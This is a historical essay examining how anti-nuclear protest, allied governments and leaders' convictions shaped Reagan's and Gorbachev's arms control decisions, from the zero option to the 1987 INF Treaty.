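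In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues instead that Reagan changed course at the end of 1983 because he had become frightened of an accidental war. The dates fit her account well. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer 83 ended, Reagan wrote in his diary about Soviet fears of attack. According to the State Department's published history, a small group of officials met the next day and discussed the need for a speech to clarify American policy. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, began drafting it that month.

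Fear may explain why Reagan gave this speech, but his interest in talking to Moscow was older. In January 1983 he signed a directive that, according to the State Department, put arms control on a four-part agenda for dealing with the Soviet Union. When Matlock joined the staff, some months before the speech, he was told that Reagan had decided it was time to negotiate. Reagan had also been saying since April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* rightly rejects the idea that Reagan changed from a hardliner into a disarmer overnight.

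The freeze fits this longer timetable better than Able Archer does, because it was already popular when Reagan's language first softened. But it does not easily explain why officials decided in November 1983, just after the Senate had rejected the freeze, on a major speech. The coming election, the protests in Europe and Reagan's own alarm explain that decision better.

### Was the change only in words?

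A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that Reagan changed nothing important until 1985. The military build-up continued, the United States deployed the new missiles in Europe, and the superpowers signed no nuclear arms treaty during his first term. Peterson says the White House worked harder to limit the political damage than to reduce warheads.

This is mostly true, but there were exceptions. The START position changed under pressure from Congress. NATO also agreed in the autumn of 1983 to withdraw 1,400 nuclear warheads from Western Europe, and a draft of the January speech in the Reagan Library cites this as proof of good intentions. The withdrawal reduced the number of warheads but did not stop the new missiles.

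Reagan's calls for disarmament also became harder to abandon the longer he repeated them. In 1986 some advisers opposed a summit with Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Donald Regan, his chief of staff, recalled that Reagan had spoken so strongly for disarmament that hesitating could have done incalculable harm to world opinion. If officials first adopted this language to calm protesters, it had the unintended effect of making the summit harder to refuse.

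### Did protest bring out what Reagan already believed?

In *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), the historian Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for decades. As an actor in 1945, Reagan belonged to a group that called for international control of atomic energy and the abolition of atomic weapons. As president, he thought an American build-up would persuade Moscow to accept deep cuts. On this view, he had planned the talks and treaties all along.

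Maar replies that historians who stress Reagan's convictions neglect domestic politics and exaggerate his role in making policy. He cites the biographer Lou Cannon, who wrote that on nuclear diplomacy Reagan was content to perform and leave policy to advisers, many of whom detested arms control. This does not refute Lettow, because a president can sincerely want to abolish nuclear weapons and still make no progress if he has appointed people who don't share that goal. But it leaves a role for protest, which could give those appointees a reason to cooperate.

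Reagan's nuclear policy is very hard to explain without a real belief in disarmament. If he had only been giving in to pressure, he would probably have conceded some popular demands that he disliked, and lost interest in disarmament once the pressure eased. But he rejected the freeze throughout his presidency and never accepted a halt to nuclear testing, and he became more ambitious about disarmament after winning re-election, when the pressure had eased. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Reagan welcomed the idea, to the dismay of his national security officials. Shultz told the State Department's arms control staff that many of them opposed abolition but "the president of the United States doesn't agree with you".

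Reagan's convictions alone do not explain his policy in the earlier years. He waited sixteen months to make an offer on long-range weapons, and few people expected Moscow to accept it. He became more flexible only after Congress had withheld money for the MX missile. He may not have thought much about the protesters. Peterson points out that Reagan's diary entry for 12 June 1982, the day of the Central Park march, mentions a terrible film he had watched but not the march. The omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that pressure reached Reagan mainly through his staff and Congress.

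Minutes of the meetings where officials revised the START position could help separate the two influences. If they showed that Reagan had argued for a softer position before Congress demanded one, and that his advisers had talked him out of it, Lettow's case would be much stronger. Maar and Cortright's case would be much stronger if Reagan had rejected a change on its merits and then accepted it to win votes for the MX. McFarlane's account points towards Maar and Cortright's case, but he was remembering years later, and he was explaining what the administration needed, not what Reagan personally wanted.

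Most likely, Reagan's convictions set the direction of his nuclear policy, while protest and Congress made his government take negotiations more seriously and sooner than it had intended. A president who did not share his dislike of nuclear weapons might have given the same reassuring speeches in 1982 and 1984 and then dropped the subject after the election.

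## Did governments offer arms control in order to quiet protest?

When Reagan announced the zero option in November 1981, protests were growing in Western Europe, where five countries were due to receive new American missiles. Private papers show that NATO governments chose and timed their offers to Moscow largely with their own publics in mind. The offers did not stop the protests, but they helped governments deploy the missiles. A few years later, the zero option made it hard for those governments to keep the missiles.

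### The neutron bomb and the dual-track decision

NATO had an earlier dispute with the public over the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen warhead that kills mainly by radiation and does less blast damage than an ordinary nuclear weapon. The bomb caused an international uproar in 1977, and Carter made the main concession. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*, he deferred production in April 1978, after almost a year of indecision, but did not cancel the weapon. Reagan decided in 1981 to produce it but keep it in storage. In the Wilson Center's summary of his 2009 talk, Wittner credits public opposition with making Reagan scrap plans to deploy it in Europe. Public hostility may well have kept the bomb in storage, but Reagan still moved closer to deployment than Carter had.

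It is not clear how much protest influenced Carter. Richard Burt, then a journalist, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* that Carter had never liked the neutron bomb and that less senior officials had gone ahead with a production plan anyway. Carter also wanted European governments to share the responsibility. In August 1978 he was still telling his national security adviser that he would produce and deploy the weapon if they committed to accepting it. Protest probably had its effect through these governments, because the uproar gave them good reason not to commit.

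The victory over the neutron bomb may have made the next weapon harder to stop. ADST, which collects the oral histories of American diplomats, concludes that the neutron bomb "fiasco" strengthened the Carter administration's resolve on longer-range missiles. In October 1977, NATO had set up a High Level Group to study such missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Carter's officials were not yet convinced they needed an answer to the SS-20, but the neutron bomb affair and a speech by West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt made the idea difficult to dismiss.

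The governments that took the dual-track decision in December 1979 disagreed about why they needed missiles. Barton's *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies* uses British archives to contrast Schmidt with Michael Quinlan, the leading nuclear thinker in Britain's Ministry of Defence. Schmidt thought the SS-20 had upset the balance of missiles in Europe, so NATO could do without missiles of its own if talks led Moscow to remove its SS-20s. Quinlan thought NATO needed some anyway, because it had no credible option between short-range battlefield weapons and an all-out nuclear war. On that reasoning, talks could reduce the deployment but not make it unnecessary.

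The Dutch wanted NATO to signal that an agreement could cancel all 572 planned missiles. The British and Americans refused, fearing that this would weaken the case for deployment, so the public communiqué mentioned only equal ceilings. In a secret companion document, the allies called complete elimination "highly unlikely". Barton writes that Britain accepted arms control in order to keep the allies together, not as a goal in itself. Mass protest against the missiles had barely begun when NATO offered talks in 1979, so the offer was not a response to it. However, later protesters could hold their governments to the promise of talks.

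### How Reagan came to offer zero

Reagan's officials inherited the promise of talks and disliked it. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner quotes the staff of Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, objecting to European "blackmail", and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complaining of "moaning and groaning". But Schmidt's Social Democratic Party was turning against the missiles, and in May 1981 he threatened to resign if it withdrew its support. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had already raised the problem at a National Security Council meeting on 30 April. According to the State Department's record, he reported that European leaders could not keep domestic support for the missiles without a date for talks. Reagan agreed to aim for the end of the year.

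Deciding what to offer was harder. CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), a secret memo to the head of the CIA, reported a general consensus that there was "no conceivable INF agreement" that Moscow would negotiate and that would also serve American security. The political aims therefore came first. These were to keep allied governments behind the missiles and to convince the European and American publics that Soviet stubbornness was to blame for the lack of an agreement.

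Officials on both sides of the Atlantic wanted different versions of the offer.

| Who | Preferred offer in autumn 1981 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weinberger and Richard Perle | Zero for both sides, including some shorter-range Soviet missiles | A bold offer would put Moscow on the defensive |
| CIA arms control staff | Zero, with the shorter-range missiles limited separately | Including them would make the offer look unserious |
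| State Department and arms control agency | The lowest equal number, with zero as the preferred outcome | It left room to bargain |
| West German government | "Zero plus", much the same as the State Department's | Voters expected a mention of zero |
| British government | "Zero plus", reluctantly | NATO needed some missiles whatever Moscow did |

Perle designed the strict version of the zero option. According to Time, the idea was originally European, but Perle extended it to the SS-20s in Asia, arguing that mobile missiles could threaten Europe from anywhere. He had no great attachment to NATO's own missiles. According to the CIA memo, he believed that the allies would eventually refuse them and that they made little military sense as planned.

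Weinberger took longer to persuade because, as Perle recalled, "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it" and the missiles would never go to Europe. By 13 October, however, he was recommending the offer to the National Security Council. He said that if Moscow refused, the Europeans would have "no alternative to modernization", meaning the new missiles, and that if Moscow agreed, NATO would regain the balance it had lost. Haig objected that the offer was not negotiable and would look like "a frivolous propaganda exercise".

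In early November, Allen circulated an unsigned paper that supported the zero option with arguments very like Weinberger's (Allen 1981, *National Security Planning Group Meeting*). The paper warned of a "strong current of pacifist sentiment" in Europe and argued that without a dramatic American initiative "the center cannot hold". The main danger it described was that Moscow might make a small but attractive offer, such as reducing its 250 SS-20s to 150 if NATO cancelled everything. It argued that zero was easier to defend in public and to verify than any number in between, and that proposing it could make Reagan a candidate for the Nobel Peace Prize.

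Reagan chose the strict version. Barton says he did so partly because he liked its simplicity and saw it as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. The allies had already agreed among themselves on zero plus, and the British Foreign Office learned of his decision only on the day he announced it. Reagan timed the speech to reach a European audience. His written directive gave the American negotiators no fallback position.

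That evening Burt, by then a State Department official, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a leader of European Nuclear Disarmament. He told her with a chuckle that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, "the ones that say 'No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20.'" The remark shows that officials had noticed the resemblance, but it is weak evidence that they took the idea from the banners. Burt had just lost the argument for zero plus and was at least half joking, and the Dutch had wanted to keep zero open in 1979. E. P. Thompson answered the offer with "yes, but MORE" (quoted in Knopf 1993, *Beyond two-level games*).

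### Did Washington want Moscow to refuse?

Former officials disagree about whether the zero option was designed to be rejected. Thomas Graham, of the arms control agency, called it "a formula for stalemate" and said its real purpose was to make the talks fail so that deployment would go ahead. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said he knew at first hand that some of its designers had believed Moscow would not accept it. Riveles, the retired negotiator, took the same view. Other officials told Wittner that nobody had designed it to be rejected.

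The 1981 papers support parts of both accounts. The unsigned paper said that "a protracted stalemate" would do most to help deployment, provided Moscow got the blame. But it also called the zero option "morally and, if we can get it agreed to, militarily right", and urged officials to stand by it for as long as it took. The CIA's arms control staff thought that Soviet acceptance would leave NATO better off than it had been before Moscow deployed its first SS-20. In January 1982 Reagan told Paul Nitze, his chief negotiator, that even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many. Most officials evidently expected a refusal, and some hoped for one. Reagan probably did not, and Perle, who thought little of NATO's missiles, could accept either answer.

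Officials disagree about the motive but agree that protest mattered. Reagan wrote that his proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and mentioned the thousands of people in the streets. McFarlane called it "key to dealing with that popular, street-level criticism". Edwin Meese, Reagan's counsellor, believed that Moscow had inspired and paid for the European movement, but still said the offer helped defuse it. These men had little reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence, and the secret papers support their accounts.

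So protest helped shape the American offer, but Washington would have offered something anyway because NATO had promised talks in 1979. Protest also doesn't explain why Reagan preferred the strict version, since the allied governments facing the demonstrations had asked for zero plus.

In his article, Knopf describes how protest in one country can change another government's policy. In the standard model, the two-level game, a leader bargains with a foreign government and with people at home at the same time. Knopf adds allies as a third level. In his account, European protest reached Washington through allied governments and also directly strengthened some officials in the administration's internal debates. Of the 23 officials Knopf interviewed for a wider study of American arms control policy, 17 brought up the Euromissiles or European pressure unprompted.

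### Pressure from allied governments

By mid-1982, according to Barton, European public opinion was beginning to turn against the zero option, because critics took an all-or-nothing offer as a sign that the Americans were not negotiating seriously. That June, Schmidt asked for a compromise to hold off the missiles' opponents in his own party. The British and Americans turned him down because they thought that until Moscow believed the missiles would be deployed, it would accept any concession and give nothing in return.

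Nitze tried for a compromise on his own authority because he was afraid that Soviet propaganda would wear down the allies before the missiles arrived. In July 1982, during a walk in the woods near Geneva, he showed the chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, a possible deal. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of a Nitze biography, Moscow would sharply reduce its SS-20s, and NATO would deploy cruise missiles but no Pershing IIs. A White House official complained that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation" and might have undercut the zero option. The White House rejected the formula, and Moscow did not take it up either.

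The allies kept pressing Washington to negotiate. Weinberger recalled that as the demonstrations multiplied, a growing number of defence ministers urged him to do more to get an agreement. Kenneth Adelman, who became head of the arms control agency in 1983, told Boston Review that West European governments were "scared to death" of their publics. The West Germans warned Shultz, who had replaced Haig, that they needed "a real negotiation" and "not just a show". At the end of 1982 Shultz told Reagan that the allies could not withstand the pressure against the missiles unless Washington also made reasonable arms control proposals. The Wilson Center's *Euromissiles*, on a 2022 book by the historian Susan Colbourn, describes an alliance "regularly divided and in disarray" over the missiles.

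British papers show that this pressure affected even a government that prided itself on its loyalty to Washington. In October 1982 the defence secretary, John Nott, asked for an initiative on arms control so that Britain would stop looking like "the creature of the Americans". The foreign secretary, Francis Pym, advised against any public sign of doubt, while his officials worked privately with Burt on alternatives to the zero option. By January 1983 they wanted Washington to change its position because they worried that public support was slipping and that West German calls for a year's postponement might succeed. They did not believe they had convinced Moscow that deployment was certain.

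Pym put the case to Vice-President George Bush in February. Burt reported to Shultz that Pym had been "brutal" and had said that zero "has outrun its political usefulness". In the British record, Pym says only that the moment to move might be very close. Burt wanted a compromise himself, so he may have made Pym sound more forceful than he was.

At the end of March, Reagan offered an interim agreement that would leave both sides with equal numbers of warheads worldwide, while keeping zero as the ultimate goal. Perle, who had fought the change, accused the British of mobilising European opinion against Washington. Barton thinks Helmut Kohl, Schmidt's successor, had more influence on the timing, because Kohl wanted to wait until after the West German election in March.

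The interim offer is better evidence of allied influence than the zero option is, because it replaced a position that Weinberger and Perle were determined to keep. It is also indirect evidence of the protesters' influence, because the governments that asked for it wanted the missiles and were afraid that protesters would stop the deployment.

None of these offers quieted the movement, which was at its largest nearly two years after Reagan's speech. But governments needed parliamentary votes more than they needed the protests to end, and in the short run the tactic succeeded. The West German government won its vote and deployment began on schedule. Soviet negotiators then walked out of the talks. British officials believed that even a year's delay might have ended the deployment, though nobody can know whether it would have failed without the American offers.

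The Netherlands was the exception. Its government did not think it could win a vote in parliament and put off the decision on cruise missiles until 1985. None had arrived when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty two years later.

### When Moscow said yes

In September 1981, David Gillmore, a British diplomat, warned NATO colleagues to avoid a situation in which "the public posture began to dictate the negotiating position". Officials at the Ministry of Defence shared his doubts about the zero option but were less concerned, because they were confident that the Soviets would refuse it.

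The Soviet Union refused the zero option for four years. Margaret Thatcher had publicly welcomed it within hours of Reagan's speech, although she had expressed misgivings to her officials the day before. She later wrote that she had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed a zero option for Europe that left out the missiles in Asia. Thatcher wrote to Reagan about her "anxieties", which other allies and Japan shared. Reagan had at first decided to accept Gorbachev's proposal, but he then insisted on either zero worldwide or an interim agreement.

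The allies never managed this again. Just before the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, British ministers worried that people would see them as blocking an agreement, which would be "especially damaging" because they had supported zero from the start. After the summit, Thatcher concluded that Britain would have to accept zero in Europe "in the light of previous public statements" if the Russians did. This is strong evidence that the old offer constrained her, because she reached the conclusion in private and disliked it. She also had another reason to accept zero. At Reykjavik, Reagan had come close to agreeing to abolish all ballistic missiles, including the kind Britain planned to buy for its submarines, and a treaty on the Euromissiles alone looked much safer.

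In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a missile treaty conditional on limits to American missile defences. Shultz thought Washington could not now go back on its willingness to eliminate the missiles after maintaining it throughout the "volatile predeployment period". He wrote that reversing course would be "political dynamite". Thatcher and Kohl still quarrelled that June over NATO's remaining short-range weapons, and conservative Republicans denounced the treaty. In *The INF Treaty of 1987*, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) describe Reagan taking credit at the signing ceremony for inventing the zero option.

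In *Arms Control and Deterrence*, a paper written for a Dutch research institute, Colbourn concludes from this history that public pressure can shape arms control, but that there are few guarantees about how. The protesters of 1981 could hardly have predicted that they would lose the fight over deployment and then see the missiles removed on terms that Perle had drafted.

### When an offer binds its maker

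A government that offers arms control for show gives up nothing and can shift the blame as long as the other side refuses. If the other side accepts, the government must either honour the offer or admit that it never meant it, so the public can easily judge its sincerity. Backing out is especially damaging for an alliance, because governments that took unpopular weapons on the understanding that the talks were real may not agree to take more.

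An offer has to be public to bind a government. Nitze's formula committed nobody while it was secret, but after The New York Times revealed it in January 1983, Thatcher wrote to Reagan that it had "aroused public expectations" of a compromise. It also helps if ordinary people can tell when the other side has accepted. The zero option was easy to understand, but the START proposal of 1982 was so complicated that the two governments could haggle over it for years without either obviously breaking its word.

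Eisenhower's 1958 offer of technical talks had similarly bound him, but public pressure was still strong then. By 1987 the marches had shrunk, yet Shultz still feared the reaction to a reversal, so an offer can apparently keep constraining a government after the protest behind it has faded.

One can object that Washington could still have refused. Reagan had moved away from zero in 1983 and rejected a version of it in 1986, and the alliance survived both decisions. In 1987 he could have gone back to equal numbers or demanded cuts in Soviet conventional forces first. Gassert and colleagues stress that neither superpower acted just to please its European allies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* treats the offer as serious from the start and credits the deployment with making Moscow give in.

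This objection is convincing about Reagan, who wanted the treaty regardless of his old promise, but less so about the people who did not want it. Thatcher's private papers show that she gave way partly because of what she had said in public, and Shultz could also cite past public commitments against sceptics in Washington. A president who shared Thatcher's doubts might have found a respectable way out in 1987, but would have had to explain to the parliaments that had accepted the missiles why NATO's own proposal was no longer good enough.

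## Did Western peace movements influence Soviet leaders?

The zero option bound NATO governments only because Gorbachev accepted it, so the peace movements' influence depends heavily on whether he was the "movement convert" Wittner describes. His predecessors Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov had also watched Western protest closely, but mainly because they hoped it would stop NATO.

### Protest as a weapon against NATO

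The Soviet government had its own peace organisations long before the Euromissiles. It financed the World Peace Council, which collected signatures around the world in 1950 for an appeal against atomic weapons. The Soviet Peace Committee received foreign activists. Neither organisation criticised Soviet weapons.

Western opinion seems to have played little part in the Soviet decision to deploy the SS-20. In the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues, Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton cite a Central Committee official who said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had decided among themselves, under pressure from missile designers and factories. Soviet leaders then hoped that West Europeans would prevent NATO from responding.

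The Soviet bloc spent money in this hope. East Germany financed the West German Communist Party, whose members helped launch the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980. The appeal called on the West German government to withdraw its consent to the American missiles, made no demands of the Soviet Union, and gathered several million signatures. Danish authorities accused a writer of using Soviet money to buy newspaper advertisements supporting a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe, but did not prosecute him.

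The money probably helped groups that blamed only NATO, but it is unlikely to have created the mass movement. Few of the millions who signed the Krefeld Appeal were communists, churches led the Dutch campaign, and the FBI found no Soviet control over the American freeze. Soviet officials were also angry with parts of the Western movement. European Nuclear Disarmament opposed the SS-20s as well as the American missiles. In December 1982 the chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee, Yuri Zhukov, wrote to Western activists accusing the group's organisers of trying to split the movement, which suggests that they were not taking his orders.

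The Soviet authorities treated independent peace activists at home much worse. In June 1982 a few Muscovites founded a group to build trust between Americans and Soviets, and about two months later the authorities put one of them, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had been in internal exile since 1980 for opposing the invasion of Afghanistan. Some Western campaigners protested about such cases, but Brezhnev and Andropov did not value their goodwill enough to tolerate dissent.

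Western protest may even have made an early agreement less likely. Soviet leaders had less reason to give up their own missiles as long as protest might stop the American ones without any Soviet concession. Kieninger, a historian who has studied Shultz's diplomacy, argues that they blocked progress in the missile talks during 1983 because they hoped NATO would fail to deploy. The West German parliament approved the missiles on 22 November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out the next day.

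The timing fits this account but is weak evidence of what the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, was thinking. Moscow had other reasons to reject the Western offers, which left out British and French missiles and would have required the Soviet Union to destroy weapons it had already deployed.

### Scientists, doctors and common security

Some contacts that Soviet leaders allowed for propaganda also brought Western ideas into Moscow. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile defence based partly in space. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov then organised a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Vladislav Zubok says the Soviet leadership wanted the committee to expand "controlled contacts" with Western nuclear freeze activists.

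The committee's members also began exchanging visits with the Federation of American Scientists and influenced Soviet thinking about missile defence. Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, led studies for the committee that recommended against copying SDI, because much cheaper countermeasures could defeat such a system.

Doctors had a similar network, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Evgeny Chazov founded in 1980. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Chazov treated members of the Soviet leadership, which gave him access to them that no foreign activist had. In 1982 Soviet television broadcast a discussion in which American and Soviet doctors described the effects of a nuclear war.

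A third channel was an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Its 1982 report, *Common Security*, argued that in the nuclear age rival states could not gain security at each other's expense and had to seek it together. One member was Georgi Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada. After the Geneva summit of November 1985, Gorbachev brought Arbatov, Velikhov and Sagdeev into his inner group of advisers. Anatoly Chernyaev, who had spent years in the party's international department, became his foreign policy assistant in February 1986.

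That month Gorbachev told a party congress that equal security depended on "the lowest possible levels" of weapons, and that the Soviet Union needed only enough for a reasonable defence. This broke with the long-standing goal of matching the United States. The new position sounds a lot like the Palme report, but *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) traces it partly to Alexander Yakovlev, another close adviser, who had overseen a Soviet study of American military power. Yakovlev concluded from the study that five warheads would be enough to destroy the United States, so matching its thousands was pointless.

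Gorbachev later recalled that when he took charge of the nuclear arsenal, he already knew about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun. Research by Western and Soviet scientists had evidently reached him. But Arbatov, Chazov and Velikhov were privileged insiders, and the Western scientists they met were mostly experts. The marches probably mattered indirectly, by giving the Soviet government a reason to allow these contacts.

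### The test moratorium and the American seismologists

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev had said the moratorium would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused, saying it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable.

In January 1986 Gorbachev extended the moratorium on nuclear tests for three months anyway. After an American test in April, Moscow said it was free to resume testing but did not. In May, less than three weeks after the Chernobyl reactor explosion, Gorbachev extended the moratorium until August, and he later extended it to the end of the year.

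Critics of a test ban had long argued that the Soviets could cheat. To answer this objection, Velikhov proposed at a Copenhagen conference in October 1985 that private groups set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, without asking anyone's permission. The American physicist Frank von Hippel was in the audience. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe what followed in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*.

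At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and the American one in Nevada. Velikhov consulted colleagues, sought the government's approval over a weekend, and signed an agreement.

American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up three stations. They chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because small explosions are easier to tell from earthquakes at those frequencies. At the permanent stations, they placed the seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

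A private American group now had instruments running near the main Soviet test site, whereas in 1963 the two governments could not agree on even a few inspections a year. The House of Representatives voted that August for a reciprocal halt to all but the smallest tests, although the Senate did not follow for six years.

### Why a closed state could change quickly

In the United States, outsiders can lobby Congress, the press and many government agencies, but so can their opponents. The Soviet Union had no independent parliament or press, so outsiders had a much harder time reaching anyone with influence over policy. But if they persuaded the general secretary, or an adviser he trusted, few people could stop him from acting.

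*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, argues that international networks of scientists, doctors and activists were at times crucial in shaping Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. Evangelista found that these networks gave a closed society information and ideas, and encouraged moderate responses where hardliners wanted tougher ones. He drew on Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials from both sides.

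The monitoring stations fit his argument well. Velikhov got approval in a weekend, while the Soviet seismologists took two years to reach Nevada. The argument also helps explain why similar contacts had achieved little under Brezhnev, who was not receptive. When the Soviet system opened up at the end of the 1980s, activists found it easier to get a hearing, but so did the generals and weapons designers who disagreed with them.

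According to Zubok, Evangelista credits the disarmament movement with the original idea of the testing moratorium, and especially with Gorbachev's decision to continue it when the United States would not join. The first claim is weaker. Lown's physicians had been calling for a halt to testing, but Khrushchev had declared a unilateral halt in 1958, so Gorbachev hardly needed foreigners to suggest the idea.

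The second claim is more convincing. Gorbachev kept Soviet weapons designers idle for eighteen months while the Americans went on testing. If he had wanted only publicity, he could have stopped testing on Hiroshima Day, blamed Reagan for refusing to do the same, and resumed in January. The state of the Soviet economy does not explain the pause either, because it could not save much money. The American scientists helped supporters of the moratorium show that it was not a trick, and Western campaigners provided an audience that would notice.

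Some doubt remains because Chernobyl gave Gorbachev a powerful motive of his own for the May 1986 extension. Von Hippel and colleagues also took part in the events they describe, so they may overrate their importance, though the signed agreement and the stations are hard evidence of an unusual concession.

### The decision of February 1987

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to eliminate the Euromissiles, but only together with deep cuts in long-range weapons and limits on SDI. Reagan would not accept the limits, and the summit ended without an agreement. Four months later Gorbachev offered a treaty on the Euromissiles alone.

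Wittner writes in Boston Review that Gorbachev did this "in response to the advice of antinuclear activists". Activists did give that advice, but so did people who were not activists. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises many of the Soviet documents.

| Who argued for a separate treaty | When, in February 1987 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Kissinger and other prominent Americans visiting Moscow | 2–6 February | The package made progress impossible |
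| Sakharov, at an international forum in Moscow | Mid-February | SDI would not work, so it should not hold up an agreement |
| Yakovlev, in a memorandum to Gorbachev | 25 February | Time was running out to reach agreements with Reagan, and a new initiative would offset bad publicity |
| Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, in the Politburo | 26 February | Moscow had to restore the trust of the European public |

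Sakharov's case shows one unusual way Western scientists' ideas could reach Gorbachev, who had let him return from exile in December 1986. The night before Sakharov gave his speech to the forum, in which he dismissed SDI as "a Maginot Line in space", he talked in his apartment with von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists. Stone predicted that SDI would collapse of its own weight. According to von Hippel's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026), the KGB recorded the conversation and translated it for Gorbachev.

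The Bukovsky Archive, an online collection of Soviet documents, lists a KGB cover note to Gorbachev that supports the story, although the index gives a January date. Neither source proves that Gorbachev read the transcript or changed his mind because of it. By then Velikhov and Sagdeev had been making similar arguments about SDI for years. Savranskaya and Blanton mention a historian who credits Sakharov's speech with the breakthrough, but they think Gorbachev's papers indicate that other people were responsible.

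Yakovlev's memorandum was probably the most important influence. He argued mainly that Gorbachev had to act soon if he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons before Reagan left office, because Reagan had been weakened by scandal, the Republican right was strong, and an election was approaching. The Soviet Union was also about to end its moratorium on nuclear testing, which Yakovlev expected to damage Gorbachev's reputation in Europe, and he argued that a dramatic offer on missiles would help repair it.

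The Politburo met the next day, 26 February, when the Soviet Union carried out its first nuclear test since 1985. According to Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev said that separating the missiles from the package would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Wittner treats this as evidence of the movement's influence. Beside Yakovlev's memorandum, though, the remark looks more like damage control. Gorbachev was about to disappoint opponents of nuclear testing and wanted to give them something else.

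Even so, Gorbachev's fear of disappointing Western Europeans did affect what he did. He would not have needed to compensate for the test if they had not cared about testing, or if he had not spent eighteen months seeking their approval. This is decent evidence that public opinion influenced when he made the offer. It is much weaker evidence that he would have kept the package together without that influence, because Yakovlev's argument about Reagan's remaining time in office would still have applied.

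### From the offer to the treaty

Gorbachev announced the offer on 28 February, and most of the remaining concessions also came from Moscow. In April Shultz pressed him to include the Oka (SS-23), a new Soviet missile. The Soviets had tested it to only about 400 km, below the treaty's lower limit of 500 km. Gorbachev agreed to destroy all 239 Oka missiles. He also offered more thorough inspections than the Americans were ready to accept.

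The Soviet military was furious about the concession on the Oka. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, normally attended talks about these missiles, but Gorbachev and Shevardnadze brought him into the meeting only after they had made it. In May a young West German, Mathias Rust, landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister and begin a purge of senior officers.

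In July Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles in Asia as well. He and Reagan signed the treaty in December. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

There is little sign that Western protest influenced these last negotiations, as Knopf would expect. Protesters had paid little attention to the Oka, and the clearest outside pressure on Gorbachev came from Shultz. The concession also shows how much depended on Gorbachev, who could overrule his own generals.

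### Would Gorbachev have got there anyway?

Zubok thinks the worldwide movement influenced Gorbachev, but that his plans for reform mattered far more. Gorbachev wanted to revive the Soviet economy and could not do it while trying to match every American weapon. In 1986 he warned colleagues that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are at the limit of our capabilities". An agreement with Washington would also give him prestige and a calmer world in which to carry out reforms at home.

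Gorbachev's dislike of nuclear weapons also seems to have been real. During a simulated attack, he refused to order retaliation, saying that he would not press the button "even for training purposes". Soviet leaders then saw at Chernobyl what radiation could do to their own territory. Gorbachev could have learned all this without hearing about the demonstrations in Bonn or New York.

Vigil argues that talks with Thatcher, Reagan and the French president, François Mitterrand, in 1984 and 1985 also changed Gorbachev's thinking by convincing him that none of them was likely to launch a surprise attack, so he could take risks. Thatcher had no sympathy for the peace movement and told him that a world without nuclear weapons was a dangerous fantasy.

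Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 is the best reason for caution about the theory that peace movements converted him. Although the plan resembled the movements' demands, Akhromeyev and a small group on the General Staff began drafting it in the spring of 1985. They expected Washington to refuse. If it accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces and no longer face the Pershing II missiles. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the officers who drafted it, and by adopting it he made it harder for them to oppose deep cuts later.

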